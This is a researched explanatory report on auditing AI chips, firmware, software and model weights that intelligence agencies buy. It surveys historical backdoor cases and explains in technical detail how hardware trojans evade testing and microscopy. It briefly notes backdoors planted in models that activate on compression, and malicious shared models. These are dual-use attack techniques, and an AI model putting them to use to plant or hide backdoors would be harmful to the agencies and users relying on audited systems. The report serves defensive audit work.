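# Supply-Chain Security Audits of AI Hardware and Software for Intelligence Agencies

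## What is a supply-chain security audit of an intelligence system?

In a supply-chain security audit, the buyer of a product, or someone the buyer pays, checks what the product contains, where it came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. Intelligence agencies buy most of their computing equipment from commercial suppliers, and AI systems give them more to check because each one needs specialised chips, many layers of software and a trained model, often from different companies in different countries. The auditor's main concern is hidden functionality, meaning anything a product can do that nobody told its buyer about, whether or not anyone intended harm. Agencies classify much of how they carry out these audits, and most of the public evidence comes from the United States and the United Kingdom.

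### Commercial AI on classified systems

US law classes the computers at issue as national security systems. NIST, the US standards institute, defines these as systems that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence activities, for cryptologic work related to national security, for command of military forces or as part of a weapon. The definition also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except routine ones such as payroll, and systems under the standing procedures for classified information. NIST's *national security system* glossary entry attributes the wording to section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code. A parallel definition, in the United States Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), mentions only systems that the federal government itself operates. Title 44's inclusion of contractors matters for AI because a contractor usually runs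 the machines.

That contractor is most often Amazon. US military and intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon Web Services, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2026. The agencies use the models to sift large amounts of intelligence, for instance to find intercepted communications that analysts overlooked. Their classified data centres lacked the Nvidia Grace Blackwell processor that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed, and the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips, subject to approval by Congress. In November 2025, Amazon had announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centres for government customers, including its Secret and Top Secret regions, with Nvidia hardware, Amazon's Trainium chips and models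 from several companies.

The models are commercial too. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* described versions of its Claude models that agencies were already using in classified environments. The Department of Defense, also called the War Department, later agreed to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks, with intelligence among the stated purposes. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates to 1 May 2026, lists the companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the networks include Impact Level 6, which holds information up to the secret level, and adds that it was not clear how the department would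 use the tools.

Intelligence agencies are deliberately adopting AI quickly. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that his agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none existed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

### One AI server, from design to use

The AI supply chain has no settled definition. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brackett (2026) asks the US government to agree on one, and warns that a broad definition scatters effort and a narrow one misses risks. The practical approach for an auditor is to follow a single machine. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, Smith and Ingram (2025) divide an AI system into hardware, run-time environment, software infrastructure,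 data and learned models, which a server acquires in roughly that order.

An AI chip begins as a circuit design, which engineers at a chip company write as code. They license some parts of the design, such as processor cores and memory controllers, from other firms. The Grace processor in Grace Blackwell, for example, uses cores from the British company Arm. A foundry then prints the circuit onto silicon. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A packaging plant cuts the silicon apart and joins the processor to stacks of memory from another manufacturer. A server company or its contractor solders the result to a board next to network chips, power regulators and a management controller. The controller is a small separate computer that lets an operator restart or reinstall the server remotely.

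Nearly all of those parts hold firmware, the software stored in a device that starts and controls its hardware. The next layers are the operating system, the driver through which it controls the AI chip, and libraries such as PyTorch, which supply the mathematical routines that models need. The final layer is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The agency or its cloud provider may compress the weights to fit the hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression itself triggered behaviour that an attacker had planted in the model, so this step is also part of the supply chain. Every layer except the silicon then receives updates.

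| Layer | Who usually makes it | What the buyer can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design and licensed blocks | Chip company, with outside firms supplying blocks | Data sheets and manuals, no design files |
| Fabrication | Foundry | The finished chip |
| Packaging | Foundry or packaging firm | The outside of the package; the inside with X-ray equipment |
| Board assembly | Server company or its contractor | The board and the markings on its parts, seldom the full wiring diagram |
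| Firmware | Chip, board and specialist firmware companies | Compiled files and version numbers, seldom source code |
| Drivers | Chip company | Compiled programs, some source code |
| Libraries | Open-source projects and chip companies | Source code of the open-source part |
| Model weights | AI company | The weights if the company releases them, otherwise only the model's answers; seldom the training data |
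| Updates | Any of the companies above | A signed file and release notes |

Much of the table describes opaque components, products whose design, source code or training data the buyer cannot examine. Even when the buyer can examine components, their number and complexity make checking them difficult. The US National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) counts tens of thousands of types of electronic part in Air Force weapon systems, from hundreds of plants around the world, and notes that one part may contain a billion transistors. It concludes that an inspector working through them would be unlikely to find a single tainted one.

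Auditors therefore prefer to compare the delivered product with a golden reference, a design file or sample known to be clean. They can then look for differences without having to understand every transistor or line of code. But a golden reference is hard to get, because the chip company keeps the design files and a second chip from the same production line is no cleaner than the first. Brookings' *Compromised By Design?* also describes chips that someone corrupts during design. Comparison cannot catch these, because the official design file contains the change and the finished chip matches it.

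### Four kinds of hidden functionality

The National Academies distinguish two words that buyers often use interchangeably. A part is "trusted" when the buyer is confident that it has no malicious content, and "assured" when someone has verified its function and found no extra functions. Assurance is the harder test and the one that corresponds to hidden functionality, because a part with an extra function fails it even if nobody meant any harm.

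A malicious implant is something a person adds to harm the buyer. It can be very small. The National Academies describe how University of Illinois researchers gained complete access to a computer by adding 1,341 logic gates to its processor, which had about 1.8 million. Implants are easier to add to software. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public repository for Python. PyTorch's test versions relied on a package of the same name from PyTorch's own repository, but the standard installer chose the public copy by default. Developers who installed a test version this way also installed a program that collected user names, network addresses and files and sent them out.

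An undocumented feature is one that the manufacturer finds useful, such as a factory test mode or a diagnostic command, but leaves out of the manual. A vendor management function is one that the supplier intends to keep using after the sale, for example to install updates, collect usage figures, check a licence or switch off a device. The contract may mention it only in general terms, leaving the buyer unaware of how much control it gives. If an attacker learns how either one works, it can serve as a backdoor, meaning hidden functionality that gives someone access or control when they choose to use it.

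The remaining kind is an ordinary flaw that an attacker can exploit. LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting language models to other software, had one in 2023. Smith and Ingram describe how its arithmetic component used a Python command that runs any text it receives as code, so an attacker could run any program.

An auditor who knew nothing of that component's history could not tell from the code alone whether its programmer was careless or paid to plant the flaw, because code that executes unchecked text looks the same either way. An attacker who expects an audit has good reason to choose this kind of flaw, since it provides a way in and looks like a mistake. The torchtriton package was easier to judge because it contained its own harmful action, and a mathematics library has no reason to collect a user's files. When the hidden function only gives an attacker a way in, evidence of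 intent has to come from outside the product, from the record of who changed the code and when, from signs that someone has already used the weakness, or from what an intelligence service knows about the supplier.

This fits how intelligence agencies already think about risk. According to the National Academies, they treat it as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and regard a vulnerability alone as only the potential for a threat. A technical auditor can establish the vulnerability and often the consequence, but other people have to establish the threat. In the meantime, the buyer must repair or contain the weakness, whether or not it was deliberate. Intent still affects what the buyer does next, because a proven implant casts doubt on everything else from the same source, including any patch that would otherwise fix the flaw.

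Counterfeits are a separate problem and fall under the part of an audit that concerns origin. In May 2018, US prosecutors charged a parts dealer in Orange County, California, with buying used and discarded chips from Chinese suppliers and selling them as new Intel, Xilinx and Analog Devices products. Such chips tend to fail early, but they need not contain a secret function. An inspector can often catch them by checking the paperwork, dimensions and surface markings, but these checks would not reveal a change to the circuit inside a genuine part.

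### Certification, penetration testing and vetting

Certification measures a product against a published list of requirements. For example, the Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory evaluates a particular version of a security product in a particular configuration. The certificate is good evidence that the version has the listed features, but weak evidence that it has no others or that the delivered unit matches the one the laboratory evaluated. The National Academies make the same point about factory test equipment, which can test millions of transistors a second but only for departures from a narrow set of specifications.

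In a penetration test, authorised attackers try to break into a working system. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, appears to have run one in 2026. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner quoted the agency's director as saying that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An editor at The Economist later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the work was an exercise to test internal networks. In both accounts, the testers were looking for weaknesses they could exploit. A backdoor that waits for a secret signal does not respond to testers who do not know the signal, and a penetration test does not trace where the equipment came from.

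Vetting a supplier means finding out who owns it, who can give it orders and whether it is dependable. This can rule out a company before anyone inspects its products, but the findings describe the company rather than the products. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat because it would not release its technology for "any lawful use", but the White House let the NSA keep using the company's model. The label came from a dispute over contract terms, so an auditor could learn nothing from it about what was in the model's weights. A reputable owner also does not guarantee a secure factory. The National Academies note that poor security practice let malware disrupt TSMC's own assembly lines.

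### What continuing the audit adds

An audit at purchase establishes the state of one product on one day. Its findings about a chip's circuits may hold for years, although a replacement board can come from a later batch or a different plant. Its findings about anything that runs on the chip, including firmware, go out of date with the first update.

Approvals can also become outdated when the approved product has not changed. Keras, a library for building models, allows model files to carry custom code, which an attacker can use to run a program on the machine that opens the file. The developers added a safe mode to prevent this, but Smith and Ingram point out that, for compatibility, Keras still reverts to the unsafe behaviour when it opens a file from an older version. An auditor who had approved the library would need to review it again when an analyst loaded an old model. Sources of models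 also need repeated checks. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and a year later they were still finding models that used the same weakness.

A continuing audit starts with a record of what the buyer approved: part numbers, software versions and a checksum for each file, which is a short number that changes if the file does. The auditor checks every update against the record before installation, and reopens the audit when a supplier moves production or someone publishes a new flaw. Smith and Ingram recommend verifying models with checksums or digital signatures and testing them in an isolated environment before use. A signature confirms who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since signing, but it will still be valid if the issuer's own engineers, or an intruder in its network, tampered with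 the file before signing.

Classified networks make some of this easier because they are kept off the public internet. Every update must arrive through a controlled transfer, where an auditor can stop and examine it, and a backdoor that needs to contact its owner over the internet can't do so. Isolation also delays repairs, and it does less against an implant that needs no outside contact, such as one that corrupts results on a certain date.

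A supplier's circumstances can also change what an agency runs. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the government placed export controls on Anthropic, Defense One reported, though one of its sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Nobody had found anything wrong with the product, but an analyst who switched to an earlier version would be using different weights, which an audit of Mythos 5 would not have covered.

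A continuing audit lets an agency in a hurry start using a product after a limited check and learn more as it goes. By the time the auditors find a problem, however, the product may be hard to remove, and the agencies' long wait for new classified data centres suggests that replacing it could be slow. Someone also has to decide which findings would justify removal, and according to Brackett there is still no meaningful consensus on the criteria for trusted AI infrastructure.

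## Where has hidden functionality been found in equipment governments bought?

Public evidence of hidden functionality in government equipment comes mostly from cipher machines, firewalls, routers and network management software. Agencies bought these long before they bought AI servers, but AI servers also depend on encryption, network equipment, firmware and signed updates. In the confirmed cases, no government that bought the product found the problem through a planned audit of it.

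### Cipher machines with weakened algorithms

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, counts more than 100 customer nations over more than half a century. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Leichter, 2020), a post to a cryptography mailing list, repeats the Washington Post's figure of more than 120, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican.

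The weakness was in the cipher itself. The NSA helped design algorithms that looked strong to customers but that its codebreakers could solve quickly. The machines did not send copies of messages anywhere, so the agency still had to intercept them. An auditor who opened one of these machines would have found no added part and, as with a chip corrupted during design, no departure from the official design. Only someone who analysed the mathematics could have noticed the weakness, and at least one employee apparently did. According to the Post, Crypto AG engineer Peter Frutiger repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines on his own initiative, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic.

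Customers had other warnings. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, and the Baltimore Sun reported on the rigging in 1995. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of ‘Crypto AG’ Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020) credits that earlier reporting, and *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, by the security writer Schneier (2020), says the rigging itself was hardly news. Many governments kept buying from the company despite these warnings. Proof came only in February 2020, from a classified CIA history that the Post obtained jointly with the German broadcaster ZDF, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of the story. ZDF also had a similar account by the BND, according to NPR.

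### Routers that the NSA opened in transit

The NSA has also altered commercial equipment on its way to the buyer, according to *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a leaked internal article by a manager in the agency's hacking division. The article describes how staff intercept a shipment of servers or routers, take it to a secret location, install "beacon implants", repack the devices and send them on. It ranks these operations among the division's most productive.

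One set of devices went to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telephone company, for use in the country's internet backbone. After several months, an implant connected to the NSA over the network. NSA operators then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone, and they began extracting records of who called whom and from where.

The practice became public in May 2014 through a book based on documents from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor. Schneier (2015) adds in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that the published photographs showed staff opening a Cisco box, and that Der Spiegel printed the fuller text, including the Syrian case, in January 2015. The public documents do not show whether the Syrians ever found the implant.

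In its *Customer Recommendations*, Cisco denied helping any government weaken its products and pointed out that the leaked material contained no information about specific Cisco products or implant techniques. An auditor therefore cannot learn from this case whether to look for altered firmware, an extra component or both. Cisco advised customers to monitor their network traffic, which could reveal an implant contacting its operator. It later offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses, which make a particular customer's order harder to identify but don't protect against tampering at the factory.

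A golden reference should be most effective against this kind of interception. The NSA altered only the shipments it had chosen, so a unit of the same model that an agency bought anonymously elsewhere would probably be clean, and an auditor could compare it with the suspect unit.

### A changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

Encryption depends on random numbers that an outsider cannot predict. Dual_EC, a generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised, makes them from a secret number *s* and two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it multiplies *Q* by *s* to get its output and *P* by *s* to get its next secret number. Anyone who knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ* can multiply the output point by *d* to get the next secret number, because *d*(*sQ*) = *sP*, and then predict every later output. The generator drops two bytes of each output, but an attacker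 can try all 65,536 possibilities. Without *d*, the attack is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve encryption in general. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the weakness in 2007.

In October 2008 Juniper, a US network equipment company, added Dual_EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened from dozens of firmware versions. Juniper used its own *Q* and maintained that a second generator scrambled the output, which would have blocked the attack. But the second generator never ran, because a shared loop counter had passed its final value before the loop began. The same release also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, a random value that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of a connection, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to carry out the attack. As far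 as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The company has never explained how it generated its *Q*, so outsiders do not know whether anyone held the matching *d*.

In 2012, an unknown intruder changed Juniper's source code to replace *Q* with a different point. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test so the test would still pass. A separate change, in place by April 2013, added a fixed password that gave administrator access. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code during an internal review. By then, official releases had contained the replacement *Q* for more than three years and the weakness it exploited for seven.

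Several ordinary safeguards had failed. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator never ran. Testing the output could not have revealed the new *Q*, since the numbers look equally random to anyone who lacks *d*. Even experienced researchers who read the code expecting a bug in the routine overlooked the loop counter. To confirm their analysis, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a *Q* for which they knew *d*, and decrypted their own test connections. Juniper's first repair only restored its original *Q*, and the company agreed to remove Dual_EC only after the press covered the findings.

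Auditors should ask for the documented origin of every cryptographic constant and confirm that protective functions actually run. The US government used these firewalls, and either check could have revealed the 2008 weakness years before the intruder found it.

### SolarWinds' signed updates

Unlike Juniper's intruder, the people who attacked SolarWinds, a Texas software company, avoided leaving evidence in the source code. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds' Orion product lets administrators monitor a whole network, and many US agencies used it. The intruders put a program on the server that turned Orion's source code into finished software. Whenever a build started, the program swapped in a source file with a backdoor and afterwards put the original back. SolarWinds then signed the result and, from March 2020, distributed it as a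 normal update.

As many as 18,000 customers installed the update, but the intruders exploited only a small fraction of them, including nine federal agencies. The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a short laboratory test would have missed it.

Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department, one of the victims, had noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020, but that SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw in their code and found none. The security company FireEye discovered the hidden code that December while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. Its staff had become suspicious of an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account, and they traced the break-in to Orion.

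An auditor who had read SolarWinds' stored source code would have approved it, and the update's signature was genuine. To catch the change, the auditor would have needed to prove that the installed program was built from that source code, a property called binary equivalence.

### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, sold fake Cisco equipment for nearly a decade. He ran at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 eBay storefronts, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency. Through them he imported tens of thousands of low-quality, modified network devices from China and Hong Kong with counterfeit Cisco labels, packaging and paperwork. A judge sentenced him on 1 May 2024, and the US Department of Justice (2024) said his goods had reached platforms that support fighter jets. Task & Purpose reports that some went into classified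 information systems. The GSA Office of Inspector General noted that Aksoy agreed to pay Cisco $100 million in restitution.

Prosecutors also said that the Chinese suppliers had added pirated software and parts that defeated Cisco's checks on licences and authenticity. These additions meet the definition of hidden functionality, though their purpose was to pass off a cheap device as an expensive one. The published case concerned fraud, and prosecutors did not have to establish whether any of the devices could also spy on their users.

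Tom's Hardware reports that customs intercepted about 180 shipments of the fake equipment between 2014 and 2022 and that Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters demanding that he stop. He used false names and addresses and told his suppliers to send smaller parcels. An agency could have protected itself by buying only from authorised dealers and checking each serial number with Cisco. The low price was also a warning, since the fakes cost 98% less than the originals.

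### Encryption chips with a listed parent company

No hidden function has been proven in products from Hualan Microelectronics, of Hangzhou, China, but their origin raises doubts. In July 2021 the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), Hualan was acquiring American goods to help modernise China's military. The notice lists several other names for the company, including Sage Microelectronics, but not Initio.

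Initio designed controller chips, some of which encrypt the data on portable drives. Sage bought the company on the last day of 2015 and announced the purchase in a press release, available from DIGITIMES as *Chinese Semiconductor Industry's Latest Move*. In June 2023 Wired reported that Western governments were still using Initio's chips. TweakTown's *US Navy, NATO and NASA have all been exposed to shady Chinese* summarises the report and lists the Federal Aviation Administration, the Navy and the Drug Enforcement Administration among the US buyers. Researchers warned that the chips might contain a backdoor for the Chinese government, but nobody has published evidence of one.

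The purchases did not break the export rules, because the list restricts sales to a company and not purchases from it. Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained this in comments the center republished, and said officials should still treat a listing as a reason to look again. To do so, a buyer would have had to know which company designed the controller inside another brand's drive and who owned that company.

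Drive makers may refuse to disclose where their chips come from. In *In response to Wired* (2024), Apricorn, an American manufacturer of encrypted drives, called the backdoor scenario speculative and said that nobody had reported a successful attack on its encrypted drives. It would say only that its chips did not come from China. An older Apricorn security document lists an Initio controller in one of its drives. However, Cryptsoft's *Vendor Apricorn*, a list of certificates, dates that model's certification to 2013, before the Chinese purchase of Initio, so the document is not evidence about Apricorn's current products.

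Country of manufacture would not settle the question anyway. Hong Tong (2025), a Taiwanese company, announced that it had bought Initio's encryption line in September 2024 and that production had always been in Taiwan. A chip could therefore have been made in Taiwan while a listed Chinese company owned its designer. The sale does not change the chips that agencies already had.

*SYSS-2025-015* (Deeg, 2025) reports serious problems, though not a backdoor, in an encrypted Verbatim drive built around Initio's INIC-3637EN controller. Someone who had the drive could get past its encryption despite a security update. heise online's *Verbatim's encrypting USB drives remain insecure* attributes this to the basic hardware design. Deeg had also found three hardware versions of the drives with different controller chips, so an agency that approved one unit could not assume that the next contained the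 same chip.

### The disputed Supermicro report

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian company, during production in China. Meyer (2018), covering the story for Fortune that day, wrote that the servers were destined for Apple and for US military and intelligence agencies, among others, and that the chips looked like ordinary signal-conditioning components. Security testers had supposedly found them during due diligence on Elemental, a video-compression company. If the report is accurate, this would be the only case in this section where a prospective buyer's planned check exposed a hardware implant.

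Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials of Bloomberg's report that Supermicro boards contained malicious implants. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg, which had relied on 17 unnamed people, stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021. But it has never produced an implanted board, a photograph of a real implant, a laboratory report or a recording of the network traffic, any of which would have let outside engineers check the claim.

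Engineers generally accept that an implant like the one described in the Supermicro report is possible, which is a good reason to inspect motherboards. But that does not make the report true, so an auditor should treat it as an allegation rather than a known case. The same applies to China's accusation that Nvidia's H20 chips contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied.

### How the cases came to light

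| Case | Who introduced the function or part | Layer | Time before it came out | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | CIA and BND, with the NSA's help | Cipher design | Decades, with public suspicion from the 1990s | Leaked CIA history |
| Interception in transit | NSA | Network device; exact layer not public | Not public | Snowden's leak |
| Juniper, 2008 weakness | Apparently Juniper's engineers | Operating system | Seven years | Outside researchers, after Juniper's announcement |
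| Juniper, 2012 change | Unknown intruder | Operating system | More than three years | Juniper's internal code review |
| SolarWinds | Russian foreign intelligence | Software build | About nine months | FireEye's investigation of its own breach |
| Counterfeit Cisco parts | Suppliers in China and Hong Kong; Aksoy sold the parts | Whole device | Nearly a decade of sales, with seizures from 2014 | Customs checks, Cisco's complaints and a criminal investigation |
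| Hualan chips | Initio; no hidden function shown | Storage controller | About seven years after the change of owner | Journalists |

Juniper's code review comes closest to a successful planned audit, but the supplier carried it out, not a customer, and has not said what prompted it. Leaks exposed the two operations by Western intelligence agencies, and a breach investigation exposed the SolarWinds compromise. None of these cases was discovered purely by accident, unlike the XZ backdoor of 2024, which an engineer found while looking into slow logins.

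Governments have published very few planned audits, so the public record is too limited to show that such audits do not work. The main exception, the UK's long evaluation of Huawei, reported many flaws, but British officials did not attribute them to Chinese state interference. An agency that finds a foreign implant may also keep quiet so that it can feed the other side false information or avoid revealing how it found the device.

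The list is also skewed towards functions that eventually did something noticeable, such as stealing a security company's tools, and towards countries whose secrets leak. American operations appear on it because journalists were able to obtain documents from Snowden and by the CIA's own historians. Other governments may do the same things as often without a comparable leak.

For these reasons, we can't estimate how common hidden functionality is from the known cases alone. Ten known cases could mean that ten hidden functions exist in government equipment and all became public, or that a thousand exist and one in a hundred did. Functions also probably stay hidden for longer than the durations in the table suggest, because the table omits any that are still hidden, including those hidden for 20 years or more.

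Estimating how often equipment contains hidden functionality would require thoroughly examining a random sample, publishing both clean and bad results, and measuring how often examiners miss changes planted to test them. This would be hardest for chips. None of the confirmed cases involves a malicious change to a chip's circuits, which could mean that such changes are rare or that very few buyers can look for them.

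## What could be hidden in an AI chip?

An attacker could hide a circuit in an AI chip to leak data, corrupt a model's answers or shut the chip down. The circuit would stay inactive until it received a chosen signal. Researchers have built such circuits in small processors and experimental AI hardware, but most of these demonstrations used chips far simpler than those in an AI server. Nobody has publicly confirmed one in a commercial AI chip.

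### Trigger and payload

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Most designs have two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger detects a rare condition, such as a particular value on a set of wires or a certain number of completed operations, and then activates the payload, which carries out the attack. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a tradeoff in which a more complex trigger is harder to set off by accident but needs more circuitry, making it easier to detect under a microscope or in power measurements.

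Smith and Ingram list three things that a trojan in an AI processor could do: corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information. An isolated network makes extraction difficult but does not keep the trigger out. An intelligence agency uses AI to process material from its adversaries, who could put the trigger in a document or photograph for the agency to collect.

### Who could insert one

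What an attacker can hide depends on when they have access to the chip and how much of the design they can see.

| Stage | Possible attacker | Access needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed block | Engineer at the firm that supplies, say, a memory controller | The block's source code | Knows little about the rest of the chip |
| Chip design | Engineer at the chip company | The full design code | Colleagues review and simulate the code |
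| Design tool | Someone at the tool's maker, or an intruder | The program that turns code into circuits | The change must work in designs the attacker may never have seen |
| Layout | Contractor who places and wires the circuits, or someone who intercepts the finished file | The drawing of the whole chip | The chip company can check the drawing against its design |
| Foundry | Engineer with access to production files | The same drawing, without the names of the parts | Must work out what each wire does, and cannot enlarge the chip |
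| Packaging and shipping | Worker or intelligence service that handles the chips | The chips themselves | Cannot rewrite a finished circuit, only swap or add a chip |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, NIST, June 2025) ranks groups of attackers on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is 10 when a designer, a manufacturer and an integrator, who combines a company's own design blocks with licensed ones, all work together. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters most because someone who knows the chip's internals can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in normal use. The scores only rank the threats and are not based on measurements.

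In many designs, a foundry has to add hardware to the layout to insert a trojan, which makes the trojan easier to detect. Some consider the manufacturer less dangerous for this reason, but researchers have also found ways for a foundry to change a chip's behaviour without adding anything.

Rekhi and colleagues also say that attackers can insert a trojan into a chip only before packaging. However, *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a 2013 conference talk by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, includes assembly and shipping as points of attack, because an attacker at either stage could replace the whole chip with an altered copy. Large AI processors offer more opportunities for this, since each package holds several pieces of silicon. NIST plans to extend its analysis to such packages.

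The stage at which a trojan is inserted also affects who receives it. A change to a licensed block reaches every chip that contains the block, possibly including some that the attacker's own government buys, and each extra buyer might discover it. Someone who swaps chips during shipping can target a single agency, as the NSA did with Syria's network equipment, but needs to know which shipment is going to that agency.

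### Why testing misses a 64-bit trigger

A trojan could compare every 64-bit value passing through a memory controller with a secret value, and turn off memory protection when they match. The comparison would take only 63 two-input AND gates, plus an inverter for each zero in the secret value, on a chip with billions of transistors.

A tester who doesn't know the value has to guess among 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion random patterns a second, the tester would try about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ in a year, with a 0.2% chance of hitting the right one. On average, the search would take 585 years.

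More equipment helps, but the attacker can easily outpace it by using a longer trigger. A thousand testers working in parallel would have about an 82% chance of hitting the trigger within a year. If the attacker used a 128-bit trigger, which needs only 64 more AND gates, a million testers working for a thousand years would have about one chance in ten trillion. Short triggers are much riskier for the attacker, because a single tester would hit a 32-bit value in about four seconds on average. Even then, the tester would have to notice that memory protection had been turned off, which might not change the chip's output at that moment.

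Chip companies use software to choose test inputs that exercise as many of the chip's known gates as possible, rather than relying on random patterns. This works well for manufacturing defects, but *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of the 2013 work, points out that the software does not account for gates that a foundry added, because they are not in the design it works from. If the trigger is a counter, no single input will set it off, however well chosen.

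Functional testing can show that a chip gave the right outputs for the inputs tested, but not that it has no other functions.

### Trojans that leave little to see

The alternative to testing a chip is to look inside it, and researchers have designed trojans to defeat that too.

To make a transistor work, manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to particular regions of the silicon. Dopants are either positive or negative. Becker and colleagues showed that a foundry could swap the types in a few chosen transistors so that a logic gate always gives the same output. The swap adds no transistors and leaves every wiring layer looking the same. Some companies already use a similar technique to stop competitors from copying their circuits, which suggests that a foundry could do it.

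They applied the idea to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a 128-bit counter with a 128-bit key and keeps refreshing both from a physical source of randomness. The trojan, which is always active and needs no trigger, fixes the entire key and all but 32 bits of the counter. Each output then has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an attacker who knows the fixed bits to try them all. As with the replaced constant in Juniper's firewalls, the numbers still look random to everyone else, and they pass NIST's statistical tests. The generator's built-in self-test compares only a short checksum with the expected one, so Becker and colleagues chose fixed bits that produce the right checksum.

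A2, the design by Yang and colleagues, has a tiny trigger. It connects a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, to a wire that seldom switches on and off in normal use. Each switch adds a little charge, which leaks away within microseconds. A specially written program can make the wire switch so often that the capacitor fills up, and the payload then gives that program full privileges over the processor. In tests of the trigger circuit, filling the capacitor took about 7 to 14 switches on average, depending on the circuit version and the switching speed. Designers normally simulate a chip as ones and zeros, which does not show charge building up in the capacitor.

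Yang and colleagues had a small open-source processor made with the trojan inside. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area and worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not set it off. A version with a conventional digital counter would have needed 91 standard circuit elements, while A2's trigger needs as few as one. However, Yang and colleagues had chosen the processor and laid it out themselves, so they knew what each wire did. An attacker at a foundry would have to work this out from the layout. They believe existing industry tools make this possible, but they did not try it on a chip as large as an AI processor.

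*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, describes Trojans that need no analog components or unusual doping. Engineers build most of a chip from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for basic logic functions. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues compared electron microscope images of cells from four generations of chip technology to find pairs of the same width that look alike but do different things. The closest matches were mostly opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

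The 28-nanometre library, the newest studied, had five pairs that were indistinguishable by the study's measure. The 40- and 90-nanometre libraries each had one, and the 65-nanometre library had none. Current AI chips use much finer processes, and these uneven results make it hard to predict how many look-alikes those processes contain.

Dorschel and colleagues broke the security of another small open-source processor design by swapping three cells in the 65-nanometre version and two in the 28-nanometre version. After the swaps, the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected resources approved every request. The change required no rerouting of wires, so a single foundry employee, or an intruder who intercepted the file on its way to the foundry, could make it. The researchers tested the change in simulation and did not manufacture the chip.

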